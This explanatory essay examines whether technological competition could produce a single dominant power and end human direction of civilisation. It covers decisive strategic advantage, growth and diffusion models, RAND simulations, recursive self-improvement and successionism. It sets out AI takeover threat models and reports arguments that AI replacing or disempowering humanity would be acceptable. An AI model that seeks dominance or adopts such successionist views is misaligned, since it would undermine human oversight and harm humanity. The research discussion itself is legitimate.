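# Winner-takes-all outcomes and the end of the human line of technological civilisation

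## What winner-takes-all means and how the human line could end

The winner-takes-all thesis is that competition between technological powers ends with one of them dominant and its rivals gone, and that humanity could be among the rivals that disappear. Writers in two fields make versions of it. In the literature on advanced artificial intelligence, a company, a state or an AI system pulls so far ahead that nobody else can restrain it. The literature on civilisations in space starts from the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between expecting many alien civilisations and seeing no sign of them. In the physicist Alexander Berezin's "first in, last out" proposal, for example, the first civilisation to spread between the stars wipes out the rest. The reasoning is similar in both fields, but writers on AI can study real firms, arms races and working systems, while writers on space have only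 one known civilisation to generalise from.

Many contests are nothing like this. If one of two bakeries on a street works a little harder, it sells a little more bread and both stay open, because shares stay roughly proportional to effort. In a winner-takes-all contest a small lead ends in one party holding nearly everything and the others nearly nothing. Economists often cover both kinds with one formula. If two contestants put in efforts x and y, the first gets the share

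x^r / (x^r + y^r),

where r measures how steeply the contest rewards being ahead. At r = 1, efforts of 51 and 49 bring shares of 51% and 49%. At r = 100 the same efforts bring about 98% and 2%.

A repeated contest can favour the stronger side much less in each round and still end with one side holding nearly everything. Suppose each side puts everything it won into the next round. Each round then raises the ratio between them to the power r. At r = 1 the ratio never changes. At r = 1.1 the contestant that began with 51% holds about 99% after fifty rounds, and at any value below 1 the one behind catches up. This toy model leaves out copying, alliances and third parties, but it shows why so much of the argument depends on whether technological leads compound or shrink.

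### Singletons and decisive advantages

A world with one dominant power is usually called a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A singleton could also form without anyone seizing power, if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or if a moral code spread that told its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people followed such a code and could enforce it, everyone else would have an incentive to join. Bostrom sees reasons to want a good singleton, including an end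 to arms races, and thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form some kind of singleton.

A singleton does not have to result from a winner-takes-all contest. It could be a set of enforced norms that everyone has come to accept, with no defeated rival. Bostrom's definition excludes a world government if independent space colonies or alien civilisations are within reach of Earth. It also allows many singletons to exist at once if they are too far apart to affect one another, so a power that had won everything on Earth might still lag behind others elsewhere in the galaxy.

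A decisive strategic advantage is the position from which one party could impose a singleton. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term for a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. Koichi Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, requiring the holder to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. The lead required depends on the opponents. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough. A party could also hold the advantage but choose not to rule anybody, leaving the world without a singleton.

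Writers on AI expect such an advantage to come from superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. But intelligence alone does not amount to domination. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can excel at mathematics and science yet have little influence outside the setting where people use it. Its influence also depends on what it can reach, with what permissions and for how long.

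### What can happen to a loser

Elimination means the end of a rival as an independent actor, which can happen in several ways. The winner may kill the rival, as Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, razing the city and selling the survivors into slavery. It may disarm the rival, as the Allies disarmed Japan in 1945 while leaving its population and much of its state in place. It may absorb the rival, as the kingdom of Qin had annexed the other warring Chinese states by 221 BC. Or it may outcompete the rival and leave it without the resources to carry on, as tractors did to working horses. Farmers had nothing against the horses but stopped keeping them when the animals cost more to feed than they earned.

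An argument can easily shift from one of these fates to another partway through. A leader's reason to want its rivals disarmed is not necessarily a reason to want them dead, since disarmament may give the leader everything it wants. The fates also differ in how final they are. Japan has armed forces again, and annexed peoples have sometimes regained their independence.

### Three ends of the human line

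The human line is the course of technological development that humans began and still direct. It could end through extinction, permanent disempowerment, or replacement by artificial successors.

Sienicki and Sienicki use "extinction" literally, to mean that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. People live all over the planet, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an argument for extinction has to explain how the survivors would die as well as how institutions would collapse.

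In permanent disempowerment, humans survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but have permanently lost any real influence over the future. This need not begin with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route in which people and institutions hand decisions to automated systems that look more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable on its own, and people may keep their formal authority throughout, yet lose the practical means of taking decisions back. Delegation is not disempowerment as long as people can still change the objectives or replace the system. Permanence is hard to establish, because even a long period without control does not prove that people can never regain it.

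Some people in the AI industry already rank this among the better outcomes. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who thinks it is the only possible outcome for humanity once superintelligence arrives, and much better than what he fears most, which is that everyone might die. This is the view of one unnamed employee, but Teslo found the attitude common enough after three weeks in San Francisco. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) groups extinction and permanent subjugation into a single "extinction doctrine", which makes sense for asking whether humans would lose control of a superintelligence but is less useful for asking what would happen to them afterwards.

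Sienicki and Sienicki also list an irreversible collapse of civilisation that some humans survive. A war between technological powers could cause such a collapse, but it would be an unusual winner-takes-all outcome because nobody would have won.

Replacement means that technological civilisation carries on under machines after humans have died out or lost their place in it. Replacement therefore overlaps with extinction and disempowerment. Its distinctive feature is that something humans made continues, and some people think this completely changes how the outcome should be judged morally.

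### Whether machine successors would be descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for machine heirs in *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but denied that this would be oblivion. He argued that humans pass on culture as well as genes. This culture is a growing body of knowledge kept in brains, libraries and computers, and machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass culture from one generation to the next without human biology. On this view, the most important part of humanity would be passed on even if its DNA were not. In a 1995 *Wired* interview recorded by Elon University, Moravec predicted that by 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots, and that machines would in time gently eliminate humans while remembering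 them kindly as their creators.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta known for his work on reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), argues that succession is inevitable. He set out the reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
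- Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

The successors could be AIs or AI-augmented humans. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton recommends that people embrace the change with courage and pride. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

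Sutton's remark that humans lack a unified view amounts to saying that they have no singleton. If they had one, they might decide to stop. His premise that intelligence leads to power is close to the winner-takes-all thesis itself, and he gave little support for it in the interview. Humans dominate less intelligent animals, but the cleverest people do not usually run governments or own the most land. Even a sound argument that succession will happen does not show that the successors would be kin. Sutton more or less grants this, since he told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as "not us".

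Patel accepted all four premises but doubted that kinship should comfort anyone. He said that Nazis were human too, and that people would have good reason to worry about handing power to a future generation of them. If he is right, kinship adds very little to the argument, which depends instead on how the successors would behave.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit objects that replacing humanity would lack legitimacy. Most people want their own children to inherit the future, so replacement would have to come mainly through force or trickery. It might also irreversibly destroy things whose value nobody yet understands. He grants that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover, but he accuses successionists of sliding from that claim to the much stronger one that the handovers likely to happen by default are good. Most of the essay is about why these ideas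 spread. He thinks they relieve the discomfort of people building a technology they know to be dangerous. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether Moravec was right, and Kulveit treats the two questions separately.

The view has supporters inside the industry. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports that a researcher from a major AI company told her at a New York symposium that it would be okay if humans did not survive, because AIs trained on human text would in some sense carry on the human spirit. Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good reply to anyone who ranks species from a cosmic standpoint, but it doesn't settle what humans would owe to machines that also valued their own lives.

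Another argument for replacement, which doesn't depend on any family relation, is that if the goodness of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it, a vast population of barely happy AIs could outweigh human civilisation. This is an AI version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. *Eigenism* (2026) rejects the sum and gives the most moral weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to a group, so billions of interchangeable agents add little. This counters the argument for replacing humans with mass-copied AIs, but it seems less able to counter the argument for replacing them with a smaller number of distinctive AIs that have close ties to one another.

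Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject a handover to machines but still want posthumans to take over from the biological species. These people want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. It can be hard to tell which kind of successor a public statement refers to. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main one). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humanity.

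If the human line is the one that humans still direct, then rule by machines ends it, whatever people call the machines. Whether uploaded humans would continue it is harder to say, and probably depends on how much of the person survives the transfer. Neither point settles whether the end of the line would be a loss. Sutton said that such change should be voluntary, which is fairly close to Kulveit's position.

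### Four steps from a lead to the end of the human line

The thesis in its full form is a chain:

1. A lead grows.
2. The lead becomes power over rivals.
3. The leader removes its rivals.
4. Humans are among them.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that, for AI catastrophes in general, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

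A lead may fade through diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others by trade, copying, theft or independent discovery. Takahashi assumes that inventions spread after a while and that imbalances of power even out, though he allows that a chance advantage could become decisive before others catch up. Even a lead that grows may not give the leader power over everyone. Takahashi reasons that, because the computation needed for many problems rises steeply with their size, extra computing power adds only a little foresight, and an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival to be safe from surprise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a school of thought which holds that AI will take over much human work but will not give any actor the military technology to prevail over all others.

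A leader with the power to remove its rivals may not want to. It might insist on obedience in a few matters of security and otherwise leave them alone. The rivals it does remove may be other laboratories, other states or other AIs. If the winner is a human government or company, the human line continues, although most people may have no say in its future. In the space version, the leader is an alien civilisation and humans are one of its rivals, so the only doubt is about the earlier steps of the argument.

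The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. As an illustration rather than an estimate, a 70% probability for every step would give about 24% for the chain. That would not be the probability that the human line ends, because the line could end in other ways. In what Takahashi calls the ecosystem scenario, no AI ever gains a decisive strategic advantage, but human activity comes to depend on a network of autonomous systems that nobody can shut down. Humans might then lose their influence over the future even though there is no winner.

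## How an early lead grows or fades

The path from an early lead to the end of the human line begins with a growing relative lead, which ordinary economic growth does not produce. Under exponential growth, an economy expands by the same percentage every year, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy were eight times the size of Britain's and both grew at the same rate, it would still be eight times the size in a century, although the gap in dollars would be far larger.

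Superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises over time, works differently. Tom Davidson explores the consequences in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), using the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k Y₀ t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment works out at k times the economy's current size, so bigger economies grow faster. With k = 0.001, economies of 60 and 40 start out growing at 6% and 4% a year and end up very far apart:

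| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | about 118 | 98% |

Two months later the equation makes the larger economy infinite, so it can only describe a period before growth runs into physical limits.

The smaller economy stays the same length of time behind the larger one. It reaches 60 after eight years and four months, and it reaches 600 eight years and four months after the larger one did. The larger economy still pulls further ahead in size, because as growth speeds up it expands more within the same delay. Davidson gives an example with less extreme growth. If the leader's economy is 50% bigger and both are growing at 3%, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader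 is then 128 times bigger and has over 99% of their combined output.

Such growth could come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can do. An economy today cannot quickly turn its output into more workers, but with AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Davidson thinks it plausible that, near the limits of technology, both the AI workforce and physical infrastructure could double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, a lead in AI might still make a country rich, but it would not bring dominance through this kind of growth.

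### Trade and the half-of-output threshold

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade freely with one another grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while everyone's growth was accelerating, those countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

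He thinks the leader in AI might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce about 70% of the total. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two thirds. The analogy is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and its share never came near half.

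An alliance could cross the threshold sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output. If Canada alone left, the group would fall below half, so the argument depends heavily on the members remaining allied.

A further difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on specialised suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch lithography company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to recreate their knowledge from scratch. Davidson replies that a break in trade hurts both sides. If everyone's output fell by two-thirds, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The loss might not last long when output doubles every year, or eventually every week. The leader could also reduce trade gradually,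 or threaten to end it to get terms that preserved its lead.

This reply seems right about the size of the sacrifice but less reliable about how it would be divided between the leader and its rivals. A leader without access to the only maker of a vital machine could lose much more than its rivals and drop below the threshold. The outcome would then depend on how quickly its AIs could find a substitute and whether the excluded supplier teamed up with a rival in the meantime.

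### Whether followers can copy fast enough

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A country behind the frontier can often copy discoveries that the leading country had to make for itself. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century, partly because they could adopt existing technologies.

AI has spread in a similar way. When OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph of the model's performance against the computing power it used to answer. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques, and released a reasoning model, R1, about four months after the first o1 preview. Customers who buy access to an AI can also train other models on its output, and those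 who buy a chip or a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

Commercial incentives push the same way. Suppose American companies develop AGI first. Their AIs can do a lot of thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The most profitable use of the AIs might be to guide workers in German factories, who would build robots there. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that made the country richer and that competing American companies wanted to make.

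Davidson therefore expects a good deal of diffusion by default. He thinks a government might try to block it after a coup by a small group that used obedient AIs to run the state, or in a contest between ideological blocs that extended today's export controls on AI chips. He says he is least sure about this part of the argument.

A single company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that helped its rivals, but it would start from a much smaller base. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories would have to double that stock every month for nine months to exceed the world total. He expected a doubling time closer to a year immediately after AGI and thought the company would probably fail. He later thought its chances were better, because its AIs might be well beyond AGI by the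 time it lost its lead.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that leaks might not keep pace with research. He starts from a forecast that progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects advancing together. People would still be running companies and governments, so secrets would leak at roughly the present rate. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. If progress were ten times faster, a three-year delay would be like a thirty-year delay during the Industrial Revolution.

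Kokotajlo also argues that a project can lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Every project can use public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of everyone. Suppose a leader makes 12 discoveries a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and every project publishes half of its discoveries. Each year the public pool grows by 51, the leader's total by 57 and each rival's total by 56. The leader's advantage over each rival therefore grows by one discovery a year, even though the rivals together make 90.

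In percentage terms, however, this lead doesn't grow. The leader stays less than 2% ahead for as long as the rates hold. The percentage lead grows only if the leader's larger stock of discoveries makes it discover faster, which Kokotajlo expects but leaves out of the basic model. Secrecy can therefore preserve a lead but can't make it compound on its own. He estimated a chance of 30% or more that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage under these conditions, and described his case as an argument by analogy.

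His argument about leaks becomes stronger once AIs do the research. Few or no humans would then know the important details, and a human spy could not take a job among AIs in a data centre. A company could probably stop its AIs from leaking secrets more easily than it could stop a whole industry of people. The leader's AIs might also be better at defending its computers than any rival's AIs would be at breaking into them.

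Followers can also learn without spies, by buying the leader's products and studying them, and good AIs of their own would speed this up too. German engineers competing unaided with a superintelligence would take months to copy something that was obsolete within weeks. With an AI only slightly worse than the leader's, or with access to the leader's own AI through a company eager to sell it, they might keep up. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much worse the followers' AI would be during the period that mattered, and whether that period would last months or many years.

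### The danger of setting a precedent, and the resources of space

Even a bloc able to outgrow everyone else might hesitate to do so. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control the same share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

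Davidson doubts this would stop a bloc. Its members might gamble, as people do when they stage a coup, or AI might give them a credible way to promise never to split again. He finds it more convincing that members with a common ideology might not expect any faction to find an equally strong reason to break away, and that within one country the government could prevent a split. The last point assumes that the government would still control whoever owned the AIs and robots, which is much less certain if a few companies own nearly all of them.

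Growth also has to stop eventually, and when the leader reaches the limits of technology, its rivals can catch up, just as the smaller economy in the example reached every level eight years and four months late. Unclaimed resources could make the lead permanent, however. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage even if rivals copied its technology.

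This argument is less useful for explaining how a country would become dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might simply claim 60% of the resources in space, leaving its share unchanged. Its share would grow only if arriving first brought a disproportionate reward. Davidson thinks such a reward is plausible but leaves the question open, and the same question arises in the race to settle space. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

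### The RAND model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson argues that the outcome depends on whether a lead compounds faster than diffusion erodes it. The economist Tobias Sytsma modelled this with two competing blocs in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that compounds until rivals can no longer catch up. Sytsma uses the term for a set of conditions, so a bloc can meet them and be on the way to overwhelming dominance while its lead is still small.

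He follows the gap between the leader and the follower in several things:

- technology, or how good each bloc's AI is;
- deployment, or how much of the economy uses it;
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy needed to run it;
- capital of other kinds, in the versions of the model where investment adjusts slowly.

Together these determine the gap in income. Better technology encourages wider deployment, deployment produces experience and data that improve the technology, and higher income pays for more hardware. Imitation, market saturation and the follower's own investment tend to narrow the gap.

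The simplest version has plenty of hardware and rapid investment. Let x be the technology gap and z the deployment gap, both measured as logarithms of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Once any initial head start has ended, they change at the rates

x′ = ax + cz

z′ = dx + bz

where a and b describe how each gap acts on itself. A negative value means that the gap tends to close. The number c measures how much deployment improves technology, and d how much better technology increases deployment. The lead fades away if

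a + b < 0 and ab > cd.

One of Sytsma's scenarios sets a and b at −0.2, so that each gap by itself would halve in about three and a half years, and sets c and d at 0.9. Because cd (0.81) is larger than ab (0.04), the lead grows even though technology diffuses fairly quickly. He calls this a development flywheel. If AI progress stalls, with a and b at −0.25, c at 0.05 and d at 0.1, cd (0.005) is smaller than ab (0.0625) and the lead fades.

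A shortage of hardware limits how far the leader can deploy its AI, but the leader has more income than the follower to spend on chips and power. If it expands its capacity quickly enough, the shortage holds back only the follower. Suppose the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's and it spends a tenth of that income on hardware. The follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of the leader's spending. Slow investment in other capital delays the widening of the income gap but cannot prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

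Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing them at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. At the top of the range, a two-year head start gave the leader a sevenfold advantage in technology before any feedback. Sytsma then followed each pair of blocs for 20 years and counted how often the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's, which would take a difference in growth rates of about 26 percentage points a year.

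Of all the runs, about 21% had conditions under which the lead would fade, and about 51% reached the hundredfold gap. The other 28% had conditions under which the lead would widen but did not reach that gap, and the leader in these was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on the share of runs in which the lead faded.

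These proportions depend heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for a, the effect of the technology gap on itself. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so a is positive in about five eighths of the runs, which means that a technology lead tends to widen itself. Given his other ranges, all of those runs must diverge. Most of the roughly 79% of runs that diverge therefore do so because of the limits he chose for a.

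Sytsma reached the upper limit by assuming that automated research would make software progress four times faster, that half of this progress would count towards the technology gap, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after rivals copied it. These are reasonable guesses to explore, but different guesses would give quite different proportions. He describes the results as a map of possible outcomes, not a forecast.

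Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 got there through reinvestment in hardware, and 2 through the development flywheel alone. About 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. In this model, dominance without AI that speeds up its own improvement is possible but rare within 20 years.

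Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced computing with measures that slow the leader's hardware expansion. Ecosystem containment uses standards, procurement rules and similar restrictions to limit use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20, from its weakest version to its strongest.

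| Follower's policy | Technology lead feeds on itself | Technology lead does not feed on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3% to 12% | 30% to 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | under 1% | 10% to 19% |

Acting earlier helped. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the self-reinforcing cases when it began at the smallest leads tested. Sytsma concludes that waiting for certainty is itself a harmful choice. However, the right-hand column rests on only about 80 runs, and the poor results in the other column follow partly from how he built the policies. Even strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, and a is drawn from a range that reaches 0.50, so in most cases denial cannot bring it below zero. A policy that really cut a rival off from frontier research, if one exists, might do much better.

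The model also leaves out alliances and military responses, and its feedbacks stay equally strong however large the gap becomes. If copying became more attractive as the gap widened, some of the runaway leads would settle at a very large but finite size.

A more important assumption for the fate of the human line is that AGI stays under its operators' control and follows their intentions, so a dominant bloc in the model is always a human one. In reality, a loss of control would matter most under the same conditions that would make a lead grow fastest, with AIs doing the research and running much of the economy. The model can help to show whether one party could pull away from the rest, but not whether that party would be human.

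### Whether AI research feeds on itself yet

Nearly all the extreme gaps came from self-reinforcing technology, so it matters a great deal whether real AI research has started to reinforce itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to measure this. It begins with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Past discoveries can make later ones easier or, more often, harder. More efficient algorithms also give developers more capable AIs, which can help find further improvements.

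They measure each effect by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the pace of new improvements by E%, with all these effects combined and human labour and computing power held fixed. If E is below 1, growth slows as efficiency rises. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if E is above 1, growth accelerates by itself.

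Whether a lead grows or fades also depends on whether E is above 1. Suppose two laboratories have equal numbers of staff and chips, but one has better algorithms and neither copies the other. If E is below 1, the laboratory behind improves by a larger percentage each year and gradually closes the gap, while if E is above 1, the leader improves faster and pulls away. Diffusion raises this threshold, because the leader's faster improvement must then also exceed what the other laboratory gains by copying.

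Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, AI is already speeding up its own development, but not yet enough to sustain the acceleration.

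Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its inputs are poor because AI companies publish little about how they divide their spending or how much their models contribute to research. The 9% figure has also been rising, so the researchers do not rule out that the threshold will be crossed soon.

Even if AIs did all AI research, progress might not accelerate. Improvements might become harder to find more quickly than the AIs became better at finding them. The need for experiments could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on work other than final training runs. If AIs made ideas plentiful but testing each one still took a lot of computing power, progress would depend more on chips than on intelligence, and the laboratory with the most chips could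 overtake the one with the best AI.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each cost 50, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, the total cost would only fall from 100 to 50. A leader might speed up for a while, then be limited by the other part while others caught up. Whether the lead lasts long enough to matter depends on what the leader can do with it, for instance by buying up chips.

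Finally, AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at the work that makes up most of an economy. Computers can quickly check the results of many research tasks, but not of much other work. This narrow acceleration could widen the gap between two AI companies while barely changing the gap between their countries. Davidson's argument depends on broader acceleration and on being able to add factories and robots quickly.

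In a slower loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens inside individual AI companies. The loop resembles the reinvestment loop in Sytsma's model and could help a leader even if automated research never took off.

### What a short lead is worth

Leads in AI currently seem to be short, at least where outsiders can observe them. For example, R1 was released four months after the first preview of o1, although a single case is little evidence about the average. Short leads are consistent with the estimate that AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if it did, because the value of a lead depends on how much progress happens during it.

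Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of algorithmic progress that include a threefold improvement per year and, on a broader measure, a tenfold one. At those rates, a four-month lead makes the leader's algorithms between 1.4 and 2.2 times as efficient as the follower's. If research became ten times faster and the follower still took four months to copy the leader's algorithms, the leader's would be between about 39 and 2,150 times as efficient. If copying also became ten times faster, the lead would shrink to about 12 days and the leader's algorithms would again be between 1.4 and 2.2 times as efficient.

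Leads could stay as long as they are now while their importance changed enormously. They could also shrink in step with faster research, leaving the balance between rivals much as it is. To decide between these possibilities, it would help to know how much AI speeds up copying compared with original research, and how well a follower can copy using an AI that is several months out of date.

The visible length of a lead could also become a less reliable guide to its real length. Kokotajlo expects leading companies to keep their own discoveries secret as research speeds up, while continuing to use public ones. Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, so a company that kept its best AI for internal research might appear level with its rivals while pulling away from them.

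## From a lead to power over every rival

A leader has a decisive strategic advantage only once it can stop everyone else from resisting. A country might eventually get there by outgrowing the world economy, but the best-known argument for a single winner describes a faster route, in which one project's AI improves too quickly for anyone else to respond.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which he calls the takeoff, with the usual gap between a leading project and the one behind it. In past technology races, that gap has often been between a few months and a few years. The United States, for example, launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union.

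Suppose the second project is six months behind. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader will have a superintelligence for more than five months before its rival's takeoff begins. If it lasts ten years, the rival will be nine and a half years into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. Bostrom therefore thinks that a takeoff of hours, days or weeks would probably produce one winner and a takeoff of decades probably would not. One lasting months or years could have either result.

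A human organisation with a decisive advantage might not use it to dominate its rivals, as the United States did not when it alone had nuclear weapons. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, gives Bostrom's reasons for thinking an AI would be less restrained. One is appetite for risk. Suppose a government controls half the world's resources and can gamble on getting the rest, with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of losing everything. Most governments would refuse, because a second half would be worth much less to them than the half they already have. An AI that valued resources in strict proportion to their quantity would accept, because it would value a 60% chance of everything more than a certain half. Other reasons for human restraint are that people follow rules against attacking first, misjudge their own strength and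 fail to act together.

Size is also less of a handicap for an AI. As a human organisation grows, more of its staff pursue their own interests, some of them leak secrets, and information takes longer to reach the people who need it. The parts of a single AI could all have the same goal, so it could grow with less internal conflict and keep its discoveries secret.

Wu accepts most of this but doubts that it leads to a single winner. An AI with several goals might find world domination a poor way to achieve them. Followers might make their own breakthroughs without the leader's secrets, and some might be working where the leader cannot see them. Bostrom assumes that an AI's copies would stay united behind the same goals while doing different jobs in different places, but nobody knows whether developers could ensure that.

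### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Much of the disagreement goes back to a 2008 debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite its own code would use each improvement to find the next one. Human researchers have never been able to redesign their own brains, so he thought past economic growth was a poor guide to what such an AI would do. He thought a single system, perhaps in a small laboratory, could go from unremarkable to more capable than the rest of the world in weeks or less. He pointed out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and similar in design, yet humans can do vastly more.

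Hanson looked instead at earlier periods when growth sped up, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. Neither left one small group in charge, because other people copied the innovators or traded with them. He also thought intelligence depends on a very large stock of knowledge and specialised tools rather than on a few deep insights. If so, no small team could produce it all, and a project that bought most of what it needed would beat one that tried to invent everything, so the gains would be spread among many traders and copiers.

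Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs might be unable to use one another's improvements. A system improving much faster than the economy around it would also have little to gain from trade.

AI's development since then gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of data and computing power, and laboratories copy one another's methods, as Hanson would have expected. But a single general method has produced systems with a wide range of skills, which looks more like what Yudkowsky described than like a collection of separate tools. The loop at the centre of his argument has begun to operate, though Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

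### Whether a slow takeoff could produce one winner

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argued for Bostrom's conclusion without assuming a fast takeoff. He reasoned that a thirty-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer the world in the period since the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of a few months or years might be enough once progress was much faster.

His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field makes 100 discoveries a year, so that a project with 300 secret ones is three years ahead. If the pace rises to 1,000 a year, the same 300 secrets put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secrets, enough for a thirty-year lead at the old pace.

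If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader could manage this. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds, as with the two economies in Davidson's equation. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, it is as if most of the cars' acceleration came from a strong wind pushing both equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

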